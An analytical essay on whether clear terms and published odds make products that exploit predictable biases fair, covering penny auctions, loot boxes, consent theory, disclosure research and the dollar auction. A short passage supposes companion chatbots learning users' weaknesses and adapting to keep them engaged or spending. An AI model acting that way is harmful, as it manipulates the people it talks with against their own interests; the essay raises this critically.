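# Is disclosure enough for consent when AI products exploit predictable cognitive biases?

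## The argument that clear terms make a product fair

A pay-to-bid auction, also called a penny auction, is an online auction that charges a non-refundable fee for every bid. Suppose a site offers a tablet worth $500. Each bid costs 60 cents, raises the price by one cent and adds a few seconds to a countdown. The last person to bid before the countdown ends may buy the tablet at the final price. If that price is $20, people have placed 2,000 bids and the site has collected $1,200 in fees. A winner who bid 100 times pays $80 in all for the tablet, while the other bidders pay $1,140 between them and get nothing.

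The site discloses all of this, and anyone can do the arithmetic from the published rules. A seller who buys tablets at $500 makes money only when the bidders together pay more than $500, so the bidders as a group have to lose. Some may regard the loss as the price of an exciting evening, but the site makes much more money from people who overrate their chance of winning, or who keep bidding because they have already bid so much.

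Companies can state a product's terms openly and still earn from errors that most people predictably make. This applies to auctions, but also to video games that sell loot boxes (purchases whose contents depend on chance), companion apps that offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character, and other AI systems that talk people into buying or believing things. The companies' obvious defence is that these products are fair because users agreed to the terms.

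### Three predictable errors

A cognitive bias is a systematic and predictable departure from what a person's own aims and evidence support. Someone who enjoys gambling and can afford it need not be biased. Predictability makes a bias commercially useful because random mistakes tend to cancel out across thousands of customers, while a mistake that most of them make in the same direction can become part of a business model.

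The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of money or time already spent, even though it can't be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* with theatre season tickets at Ohio University. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to the box office for a season ticket to pay the full price of $15, get $2 off or get $7 off. After excluding six people who were buying as couples, they counted colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The price should not have affected attendance, since everyone already held the same booklet of tickets. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

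That is a small experiment, and the gap in the first half passes only a one-tailed test. Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires gave more striking results. They asked students to imagine running a company that could spend its last $1 million on an aircraft, although a rival was already selling a better one. When the company had already put money into the project, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it, compared with 10 of 60 who chose to start it when nothing had been spent. In another version, students with money already in the project also rated its chance of success higher, at 41 out of 100 against 34. Having taken economics courses did not weaken the effect, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a line of explanation will cure it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people who had earned a lottery by working for it swap it for a plainly better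 one, and 23% kept the worse lottery, a large enough minority for a business to profit from.

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action after having chosen it. People are thought to do this because they are responsible for the choice, as well as because of the money already spent. Barry Staw ran the founding experiment in 1976. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million of research funds to one of a company's two divisions. They then read five years of results, which showed their division either recovering or declining, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students did the same exercise but read that someone else had made the first choice. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money into their original division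 after bad results and 46.0% after good results.

Staw's result is famous, but it has not replicated well. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using advertising and product design tasks. In five, the students who received good news reinvested more, and in the other two the difference was too small to count. For *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave Staw's own text, translated into Polish, to another 365 participants, who put more money into whichever product was doing well, no matter who had picked it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students did not have enough information to know where the money belonged, so it is hard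 to call either answer a mistake. Anyone who wants to argue that escalation makes a product unfair needs better evidence than this, preferably from people bidding their own money, as in the dollar auction.

Probability misjudgment includes predictable errors such as overrating rare wins or believing that a win is due after a run of losses. The classic demonstration comes from *Prospect Theory*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. One question offered a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000. Both options are worth 5 pounds on average, and 72% of the 72 respondents took the gamble. When the sums became losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, which fits with how the same person could buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

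Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people do not weigh an outcome by its probability p but by a decision weight, written π(p). Write v for the subjective value of a sum of money. Taking the gamble then means that

π(0.001) × v(5,000) > v(5).

Each extra pound normally adds less value than the one before, so v(5) is more than a thousandth of v(5,000). Therefore π(0.001) is greater than 0.001, meaning that people give the rare win more weight than its probability warrants. This finding has held up better than Staw's. Researchers later put the 1979 study's questions to people in 19 countries, and most of the choices came out the same way, though less strongly.

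The respondents could see the exact odds. A player who thinks a jackpot comes up once in a hundred tries, when it comes up once in a thousand, has made a different mistake, and a printed probability could correct it. It is much less clear that a printed probability helps someone who reads it correctly but gives it too much weight.

### What consent does and what it needs

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses the example of a doctor examining a man for testicular cancer, which can amount to battery if he hasn't agreed to it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competent adults who consent permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Similarly, taking $60 from a stranger's account is theft, but charging her $60 for a hundred bids she chose to place is a sale.

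In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book on informed consent in medicine and research, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) write that a person who authorizes something uses whatever right or control she has to give someone else the right to act. She also takes on at least a share of the responsibility for what follows. This is why "you agreed to it" can be an answer to a complaint.

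Consent has this power only if it is valid, which writers on the subject usually take to require that the person be competent, have the relevant information, understand it and act voluntarily. Faden and Beauchamp report wide agreement on a similar list of five elements (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself), but they object to using it as a definition. A physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything to her. On their account, informed consent requires that a person intentionally authorize the act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Disclosure matters on this account only because it is a common way to produce that understanding.

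Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with a second meaning, consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A person can give one kind of consent without the other. In their example, Carol, who is nineteen, decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation in every sense except the legal one. The opposite case is more familiar online, where a click on "I agree" may satisfy the rules even though the person who clicks has authorized very little. Faden and Beauchamp were not writing about apps, but their distinction applies easily to them, and much of the dispute about disclosure depends on which meaning a company has in mind when it appeals to its users' consent.

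Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when someone has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the quality of a choice matters less than the opportunity to make it well. On that view, if a patient doesn't bother to follow a simple explanation that she could have followed, the doctor is hardly to blame. This is the most useful idea for a company with clear terms. But according to the same entry, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain again. An auction site that logs every bid is well placed to discover when its users have misunderstood a risk.

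### Four kinds of disclosure

Disclosure means telling users something relevant before or while they choose. The word covers at least four different things.

| Kind | What the company tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms disclosure | The rules and prices | Each bid costs 60 cents, with no refunds |
| Odds disclosure | The probability of each outcome, or the average loss | A loot box screen that gives the rarest item a 0.5% chance |
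| AI disclosure | That the user is dealing with a machine | A label at the top of a chat window |
| Design disclosure | That a feature exists to prolong use or raise spending, and how it works | A notice that each bid extends the countdown because longer auctions bring in more fees |

A company can make one of these disclosures in full and omit the rest. The auction site described above discloses only its terms, so a newcomer does not learn what share of bidders win nothing. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, added a warning to its text box that "everything Characters say is made up". The warning is a form of AI disclosure, but it gives users no information about any feature that might keep them talking.

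### The argument and its appeal

Defenders of a product rarely spell out how they get from clear terms to a fair deal. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. The company disclosed the terms.
2. People who have the terms in front of them understand what matters.
3. Agreeing at the start covers the costs that follow.
4. Users remain free to stop.
5. Openly disclosed influence does not manipulate.
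6. A deal to which people validly agree is not unfair.

A bidder has spent $90 on 150 bids and won nothing. She saw the price of a bid before she began, so she knew what she was agreeing to. By accepting a fee for each bid, she accepted whatever the fees added up to. She could see the countdown that kept her there, and she could have closed the browser at any point. The site therefore did not wrong her by keeping the $90.

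Most people will find this argument somewhat persuasive, and it is not obvious which step to reject. One candidate is the step from the opening agreement to the later costs. Faden and Beauchamp note that a person can authorize broadly, leaving the details to someone else, or narrowly, for one carefully described act. The bidder never saw the figure of $90, so it is hard to read her first click as a broad authorization to charge it. The company can reasonably reply that it does not need the first click, because every bid was a fresh decision at a stated price. But that reply depends almost entirely on her freedom to stop, and the sunk-cost effect calls that freedom into question. The appeal to her understanding has a similar weakness, since Kahneman and Tversky's respondents knew the odds and still overweighted the rare win. The last two premises are also open to challenge, since philosophers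 dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, and many think a deal can exploit someone who validly agreed to it.

People still find the argument attractive, and for respectable reasons. Its premise is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. John Stuart Mill's line that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign" is a standard reference in the literature on consent. It reflects the view that people usually know their own good better than officials do and care about it more. A ban on pay-to-bid auctions also applies to people who understand them perfectly and like the suspense.

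Disclosures such as price lists and tables of odds also cost companies little to produce, and an inspector can check whether they are there without judging what a loot box is worth to players. Faden and Beauchamp observe that the law of consent in medicine became mainly a law of disclosure, partly because courts needed a test they could easily apply.

It is also hard to draw any other line between fair and unfair products. If earning from a predictable error is wrong, many ordinary businesses are acting wrongly. Gyms sell annual memberships to people who overestimate how often they will go. Arkes and Blumer suspect that many viewers sit through bad films because they have already paid and watched the first part, and nobody thinks the cinema has cheated them. A critic of pay-to-bid auctions has to say what separates them from the cinema. It might be the size of the loss, the share of revenue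 that depends on the error, or the fact that the seller designed the product around it. None of these gives a sharp boundary, whereas "did the company state its terms?" has a yes-or-no answer.

AI makes each of these questions harder because a chatbot's replies depend on what each user types, whereas a printed rulebook or a fixed countdown is the same for every customer. People also tell chatbots a great deal. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and told it about her life and her sexual fantasies. A system with such information could learn a person's weaknesses and adapt while she is still deciding, and the company behind it can monitor her engagement and adjust the character's personality after release. A chatbot can also speak as a friend would. Ayrin did not believe that Leo was real, but said that "the effects that he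 has on my life are real".

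## Whether people understand the terms and odds they are shown

The argument's second premise is that people who are shown the terms understand what matters in them. People usually have to read the terms to understand them, and almost nobody reads them.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Even that count is generous, because an earlier version of the study (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) treated anyone who kept the licence page open for more than a second as a reader. In that version, the rate stayed at 0.1 or 0.2 percent across several definitions of a shopper, from someone who looked at two pages to someone who began to check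 out.

Low reading rates need not matter if a few careful customers protect everyone else. Under what economists call the informed-minority hypothesis, a seller who can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer decent terms to all of them or lose the careful ones. In one well-known numerical example, about a third of buyers have to be informed for this to work. Bakos and colleagues estimated that it would cost a software company more to offer one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, than to lose every customer who reads the terms. That would probably still be true with ten times as many readers, and perhaps with a hundred times as many. A company may still treat its customers well for other reasons, such as its reputation.

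The 2009 version left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" before paying, which is the more familiar situation now. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Participants could skip the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option, and 74% did. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which an average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on average, and 93% agreed. The terms included clauses about sharing users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and about handing over a first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed them.

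Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or gave its software away, where they had more reason to be suspicious. Skipping the licence of a large, familiar company may therefore be a sensible use of time rather than laziness.

A defender of pay-to-bid auctions can also fairly point out that these studies concern long contracts with nasty surprises in the middle, while the auction site's main terms fit on one line and a bidder who has paid 60 cents for a bid knows what it costs. Still, putting terms where people will see them does less than one might hope. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the licence was more one-sided.

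### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Governments often respond to this sort of evidence by requiring companies to tell people more. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that this is nearly always a waste of effort. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three American states and surveyed research on whether such rules help people decide. They concluded that the rules regularly fail because disclosure works only if every step succeeds. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, and companies have to present it intelligibly. Customers then have to read it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced before.

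Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that decades of simplifying disclosures have achieved little, partly because of what he calls the accumulation problem. Each disclosure may be manageable, but people meet far too many of them. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a new mortgage form that did well in its laboratory tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive, in a stack that can easily exceed 100 pages.

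Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice that lawmakers write in advance for everybody, but they do not claim that information never helps anyone. Even so, *Defending Disclosure*, a review of their book in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, give the most useful account of when disclosure works. All three favour it, and Sunstein had promoted it as a White House official, so their concessions about its limits carry more weight. They concede that people have limited attention and avoid unwelcome news. Investors, for instance, tend to check their portfolios after the market has risen but not after it has fallen. Even a short delay between a disclosure and the decision it concerns can severely weaken its effect, so odds published on a game's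 help page may have little influence on what players decide.

But some disclosures have changed what people did. In one experiment, a standard letter about the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for low earners, led 14% of recipients to claim it. A simpler letter raised that by 6 percentage points, and a more complicated one lowered it by 4. In another experiment, older people received a letter comparing what different Medicare drug plans would cost them personally. Of these people, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of those who didn't get the comparison, and the letter cut predicted costs by about $100 a year on average.

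Disclosure can also have a real but tiny effect. American credit card companies must tell customers how much interest they would save by clearing their balance within 36 months instead of making minimum payments. A study of 150 million accounts estimated that this disclosure saved borrowers $74 million a year in total, or about $24 for each of the roughly 3 million who changed their behaviour.

Other attempts have had less success. Replacing a mutual fund's legalistic prospectus with a short summary had no measurable effect on people's investments. In a different experiment, participants chose between index funds that differed in little except their fees. Most of those given a list of the fees still didn't pick the cheapest fund. Tailoring the message to each person, as a chatbot could easily do, hasn't clearly helped either. In a study of young smokers, the difference in quit rates between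 those who received personalised text messages and those who received generic ones was not statistically significant.

Successful disclosures mostly point to one clearly better action, such as claiming a benefit or switching to a cheaper plan. "This loot box is a poor bet" is also a simple message, but the player's desire for what might be inside works against it.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that disclosure may change companies' behavior more than customers'. After some American cities and counties required restaurants to post calorie counts, most studies found that customers ordered much as before. But fast-food chains with restaurants in those areas added more healthy main dishes than chains elsewhere did. The average calorie content of their main dishes did not fall relative to other chains', because their highest-calorie dishes gained calories. Companies seem to respond to disclosure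 because they overestimate how closely the public is looking. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart.

If that is the explanation, the effect may fade as companies discover that customers have hardly noticed. A game company would find this out quickly, since it can compare sales before and after it publishes its odds. Disclosure can also make the person disclosing behave worse. In experiments that Loewenstein ran with two colleagues, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised were worse off than when advisers kept the conflict secret.

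### A duty to tell and a need to understand

A company might argue that it only has to provide the information and that customers are responsible for understanding it. Research ethics has a careful version of this argument, because volunteers in medical trials often misunderstand what researchers tell them. In one survey of American cancer patients in trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% weren't sure. If valid consent required people to understand everything researchers must disclose, a lot of medical research would lack valid consent.

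Bromwich and Millum think that valid consent does not require people to understand what is disclosed to them. They imagine Dawn, an asthmatic who decides to join a study after seeing an advertisement. She gives up on the consent form after two minutes and later tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. They argue that her consent may still be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand.

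Bromwich and Millum support this with a pair of cases. In the first, a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks. The drug also has risk C, which nobody has discovered yet. The volunteer's consent seems valid. In the second, the researcher knows about risk C but says exactly the same thing. The volunteer understands as much as he did in the first case, but his consent now seems invalid, so the difference can't lie in his understanding. Bromwich and Millum argue that the second researcher has taken control of the volunteer's decision by controlling what he can consider, and that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent this.

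In a later paper, *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue that researchers must disclose more than volunteers must understand. In their view, a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. The volunteer needs to understand only that she is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be consenting to, so he need not understand the risks.

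This helps the auction site considerably. A bidder who knows that each click costs 60 cents has arguably understood what she is consenting to. The site can also replace the second premise with the weaker one that people had a fair chance to understand.

But the same account sets a strict standard for what counts as a fair chance. Millum and Bromwich say that explaining risks in English to someone the researcher knows speaks only Spanish is as bad as not explaining them. They apply the same reasoning to methods of communication that researchers know to be ineffective when better ones are available, including methods that ignore people's cognitive biases. The auction site knows what share of its bidders win nothing, and that figure is clearly relevant to someone deciding whether to bid.

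The site's best defence is that customers don't expect to be told. People expect a doctor, but not a shop, to volunteer bad news. Millum and Bromwich were writing about medicine, and this difference may be enough to excuse a shop that doesn't disclose its profit margin. The defence is harder to accept from a business that depends on customers misjudging their chances, because it lets the business tell customers less when they expect less.

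### What a 1% chance costs

Odds disclosure looks more promising than a contract because a single number is easy to read. Suppose a game sells draws at $3 each and states that every draw has a 1% chance of producing a particular sword. A player who keeps drawing until she gets it needs 100 draws on average. To see why, write E for the average number of draws. She makes one draw, and 99% of the time she is then back where she started, so

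E = 1 + 0.99 × E,

which gives E = 100. The average cost is therefore $300.

Few players will pay exactly the average. Since the draws are independent, the chance of having no sword after n draws is 0.99ⁿ.

| Draws | Total cost | Chance of still having no sword |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | 90% |
| 69 | $207 | 50% |
| 100 | $300 | 37% |
| 200 | $600 | 13% |
| 299 | $897 | 5% |
| 459 | $1,377 | 1% |

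Half of players get the sword for about $207 or less. But more than a third still don't have it after spending $300, and about one in twenty need to spend roughly $900 or more.

The label "1%" gives the chance of success on one draw, but the player is deciding how long to keep drawing. To find her chance over several draws, she has to raise 0.99 to the number of draws and subtract the result from 1. Someone who reads 1% as "one in a hundred" could easily assume that 100 draws will be enough. The label is even more confusing for a player who has already made 100 unsuccessful draws. On average she still needs another 100 to get the sword, at a cost of another $300, because her earlier draws don't improve her odds.

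Companies can also publish odds that are true but of little use. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apex Legends, a shooting game that reports odds only for whole tiers of items. If each draw cost $3 and had a 1% chance of yielding an item from a tier of 20 equally likely swords, a player who wanted a particular sword would have a 1-in-2,000 chance per draw and would pay $6,000 on average to get it.

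China requires game publishers to disclose precise probabilities for loot boxes, but the title of a 2024 paper by Leon Xiao and others, cited by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, calls compliance "suboptimal". Approximate odds for the tiers in the shooting game Counter-Strike are on record in China, but the game does not show them in countries that don't require it. Outside video games, Pop Mart, which sells collectible toys in sealed boxes, displays equal odds for every figure in a series. This implies odds of one in 13 for the rare "hidden" figure, which actually turns up once in 144 boxes. The true odds are in the fine print on Pop Mart's website.

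### Buyers who can see the odds

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of hiding the odds from effects that persist when the odds are shown. They recruited 802 people in the United Kingdom, made half sellers and half buyers, and admitted only those who correctly answered questions about the rules. The product was a lottery without the lights and music of a real loot box. It offered a 1% chance of a jackpot of between 100 and 180 coins, a larger chance of winning 10 coins, and otherwise nothing. A lottery was worth 4.3 coins on average across all versions.

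One group of sellers had to show all the odds. A second group could hide the jackpot's odds by merging them with the smaller prize's, so a buyer might see a 30% chance of winning "either 10 or 140". A third group could add the five best results from 400 random draws, which would mostly be jackpots, and a fourth could do both. The experimenters told buyers exactly how they had generated the five results. Buyers then stated the most they would pay and how many jackpots they would expect in 100 tries.

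| What the buyer saw | Average number of jackpots expected in 100 tries | Average price offered, in coins |
|---|---|---|
| All the odds | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| All the odds and the five best results | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Jackpot odds hidden | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Jackpot odds hidden and the five best results | 21.2 | 23.1 |

Sellers who had a choice used at least one of the devices in 77% to 91% of cases, depending on what was available. They came from the same pool as the buyers and had no training in game design.

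Publishing the odds clearly makes buyers' expectations more realistic, but they remain too high. Buyers who couldn't see the jackpot's probability expected almost four times as many jackpots as those who could. Yet buyers who saw "1%" on the screen still expected about five jackpots in 100 tries and offered around three times what the lottery was worth. Showing a few lucky results alongside the odds nearly doubled their expectations. Pokémon TCGP, a mobile card game, likewise states its odds openly and gives the most prominent places to players who show off rare cards.

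Several features of the study make these numbers less certain. The researchers did not pay buyers for accurate beliefs, and a few wild guesses can raise an average. Sellers chose what most buyers saw, so the comparison between formats is not purely random. Only one pair in seven could win real money.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues blame the overspending on overoptimistic beliefs. Across all formats, buyers offered 16.6 coins on average, and the lotteries would have been worth 17.6 coins if the buyers' beliefs had been right. These averages are close partly because they combine formats with opposite gaps. When the jackpot's odds were hidden, buyers offered much less than their own beliefs implied. When all the odds were visible, they offered more than their beliefs implied, 12.7 coins instead of 9.1. So mistaken beliefs account for a little over half of the overpayment when all the odds were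 visible. The rest could come from the overweighting of rare wins that Kahneman and Tversky described, or from enjoying a gamble, in which case it may not be an error.

Buyers' behaviour outside the experiment suggests something similar. Of the 285 who knew what loot boxes were, 20% said they had at some time spent more on them than planned. Buyers who offered high prices in the experiment were somewhat more likely to have overspent in this way, but those with inflated beliefs about the jackpot were not significantly more likely to have done so. A questionnaire about gambling habits predicted overspending better than either measure. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues favour transparency rules over bans. Their results are good grounds for requiring companies to publish the odds, but much weaker grounds for requiring nothing more.

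### "Returns 96%" and "keeps 4%"

Players can also misread the odds shown on gambling machines. A machine that "returns 96%" of stakes also "keeps 4%" of them, but a player with $100 could easily take the first phrase to mean that she will go home with about $96. The percentage applies to every dollar she stakes, including winnings she stakes again. If she bets her $100 once, she has $96 left on average. If she keeps betting whatever she has, the average falls to about $66 after ten rounds and $13 after fifty. Someone who plays ten $1 spins a minute loses $24 an hour on average.

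A player who reads "keeps 4%" at least learns that there is a loss, but she still has to work out what 4% will cost her. Research on loans suggests that stating the amount in dollars would be better. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertrand and Morse with customers of payday lenders, whose loans typically carry an annual interest rate of around 450%. Some customers saw that rate next to the rates for car loans and credit cards. Others saw what the loan would cost in dollars compared with credit card debt, and others learned how many borrowers end up renewing their loans. The dollar figures reduced borrowing the most, although the effect was modest and only marginally significant. The information about renewals had less effect, which is discouraging because it is the closest of the three to telling a bidder how many bidders win nothing.

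A notice that players lose $24 an hour would probably inform gamblers better than either percentage, but they might keep playing anyway. When researchers in Mexico told parents whether their children were overweight, the parents became much more accurate at judging their children's weight, but none of the behaviour the researchers measured changed significantly.

### Ignorance and bias

If someone would act differently if she understood the facts, her problem is ignorance, and information can fix it. This is true of a newcomer who thinks most people win something in a pay-to-bid auction, and of a player who thinks 100 draws at a 1% chance guarantee a sword. The newcomer needs to know how many people win, a figure the company already has. The player knows the odds of a single draw but not what they imply over many draws, so a table of costs like the one above would help her more than seeing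 "1%" again. A company that could easily provide this information but doesn't has little basis for claiming that its customers understood what matters.

Better information will not always reduce spending. If players guess that a prize comes up once in a thousand draws and the true rate is once in a hundred, publishing the odds may well increase sales. Loewenstein and colleagues raise the same possibility about cigarettes, because some research suggests that smokers overestimate the risks, though the economist who did that research was also a paid consultant to cigarette companies. An odds label can increase sales and still serve its purpose, which is to let people choose based on the facts.

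Other errors persist even when people have correct information. Researchers can find them by giving people the facts, checking that they can repeat and apply them, and then seeing what they do. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents could see the exact odds and most still took the gamble, and investors who were shown a list of fees still chose expensive funds. It is often hard for an observer to tell which kind of error a customer is making. A player who has spent $300 trying to get the sword, without success, might read a notice that her next draw has the same 1% chance as her first and that she should expect to spend another $300. The notice might stop her if she had thought the sword was due, but if she is carrying on because she can't bear to have spent $300 for nothing, she may agree with it and still pay for another draw.

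## The dollar auction: known rules and rising costs

A player who reads an accurate notice, agrees with it and pays for another draw has not misunderstood the terms. The company can appeal to the argument's third premise, that by agreeing at the start she accepted the costs that followed. The dollar auction tests this premise well because its rules take a few sentences and there is no fine print.

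The economist Martin Shubik introduced the dollar auction to the academic literature in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Bidders may not make deals with each other.

Suppose Ann opens with 5 cents, Ben bids 10, and they take turns raising the price by 5 cents. The table shows what the trailing bidder can expect at several points.

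| Leading bid | Trailing bid | The auctioneer collects | Trailing bidder stops | Trailing bidder raises and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, $0.10 | Ann, $0.05 | $0.15 | loses $0.05 | gains $0.85 |
| Ben, $0.50 | Ann, $0.45 | $0.95 | loses $0.45 | gains $0.45 |
| Ann, $0.55 | Ben, $0.50 | $1.05 | loses $0.50 | gains $0.40 |
| Ben, $1.00 | Ann, $0.95 | $1.95 | loses $0.95 | loses $0.05 |
| Ann, $1.05 | Ben, $1.00 | $2.05 | loses $1.00 | loses $0.10 |
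| Ann, $2.05 | Ben, $2.00 | $4.05 | loses $2.00 | loses $1.10 |

When Ann bids 55 cents against Ben's 50, the two bids total more than a dollar, so the auctioneer is certain to profit, although one bidder could still come out ahead. Once Ben bids $1.00, neither bidder can come out ahead. Ann will lose 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. If she bids again, Ben must choose between losing $1.00 and trying to lose only 10 cents, and the rules set no limit on how long the bidding can continue.

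### Why the next bid can make sense

It is tempting to blame the sunk-cost effect, but the last two columns of the table always differ by 90 cents, no matter how much the bidders have already committed. Raising adds 10 cents to what Ann owes and wins her a dollar if Ben then stops. If q is the probability that he stops, raising pays on average when

q × $1.00 > $0.10,

which means when she thinks he is more than 10% likely to stop. Her earlier bids don't enter into the calculation, and the answer is the same at 15 cents as at $15. A clear-headed bidder with no sunk-cost bias could therefore go well past a dollar, one reasonable raise at a time.

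The trouble is that Ben can reason in the same way. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, show that two rivals are in equilibrium if whoever is behind raises with probability

1 − 2d/v,

where d is the size of a step and v is the value of the prize. With 5-cent steps and a dollar prize, that is 90%. Each bidder then stops 10% of the time, which is just enough to leave the other indifferent between raising and quitting. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* compares bidding in this kind of equilibrium to playing a lottery in which the other players' strategies set the odds.

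In the version of this equilibrium that earns the auctioneer the most, someone opens at 5 cents, a second bidder comes in 95% of the time, and the trailing bidder then raises 90% of the time at each turn. Each bid's expected winnings equal the amount it adds to what the bidder must pay, so total payments average exactly $1.00, though individual auctions vary widely. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the bidding passes a dollar with probability 0.95 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13%.

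Shubik suspected that rational bidders would, on average, pay more in total than the prize was worth. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that no equilibrium brings in more than the prize's value on average, and many bring in less. In the one that brings in the least, someone bids 5 cents and everyone else stays out because they expect a ruinous fight if they join. So if an auctioneer regularly collects $3 for a dollar, the bidders must be departing from equilibrium. They may be chasing sunk costs, enjoying the contest or misjudging each other.

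Bidders need only misjudge slightly for the auctioneer to profit. Once two people have bid, the auctioneer collects an average of $1.05 if the trailing bidder quits 10% of the time, and $2.05 if she quits 5% of the time. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation seen in experiments may be only a failure of coordination, as when each bidder expects the other to give way. This is a good reason not to attribute every high price to the sunk-cost effect. But people who keep expecting their rivals to quit, in auction after auction, are also making a predictable error that earns the auctioneer just as much.

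Barry O'Neill's older solution, from 1986, avoids escalation by assuming that both bidders have the same fixed budget and know it. Suppose each has $2.50. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50, so a bidder who has already bid $1.55 would raise to $2.50, paying another 95 cents to win a dollar. Her rival can see this, so he should drop out at that point. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would raise to $1.55, so her rival should drop out once she bids 60 cents. The first bidder should therefore open at 60 cents, and the second should not bid.

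With budget b and prize s measured in bidding steps, the general rule is

opening bid = (b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. Here b is 50 and s is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 steps, or 60 cents. *More Escalation* (2008), a textbook chapter, contains a proof.

The theorem needs both bidders to follow this reasoning and to trust each other to follow it. They must be free to raise by more than one step, and must decline a raise that would only break even. Above all, they have to know the budget precisely. If each has $2.85, the right opening bid is 95 cents, but if each has $2.90, it is 5 cents. Guests at a party don't know each other's budgets to the nearest nickel. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) also objects to applying results from finite games to auctions that can go on forever, where refusing ever to bid is not an equilibrium,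 because if everyone else refuses, a 5-cent bid wins the dollar.

### Bidding in classrooms

Shubik played the game at parties. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes his advice to hold the auction "when spirits are high and the propensity to calculate does not settle in" until at least two people have bid. Shubik reported that total payments of between three and five dollars were not uncommon. This is an anecdote from the auctioneer, but his advice suggests that guests who know the rules are more profitable when they aren't thinking about them.

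Business schools took up the game with larger sums. *How much will you give me for my $20 bill*, a newsletter essay, repeats a claim by the psychologist Max Bazerman that he earned more than $17,000 by auctioning $20 bills to MBA students. In almost 200 auctions, the top two bids never totaled less than $39.

*A Very Extreme Case of the Dollar Auction* (Murnighan, 2002) describes the most famous case. In a class of about 70 executives, one $20 bill sold for $54, and bidding for a second reached $2,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murnighan raised the minimum increment from $1 to $50 as the bidding went on and did not collect the full amount. Some bidders may have guessed that he wouldn't.

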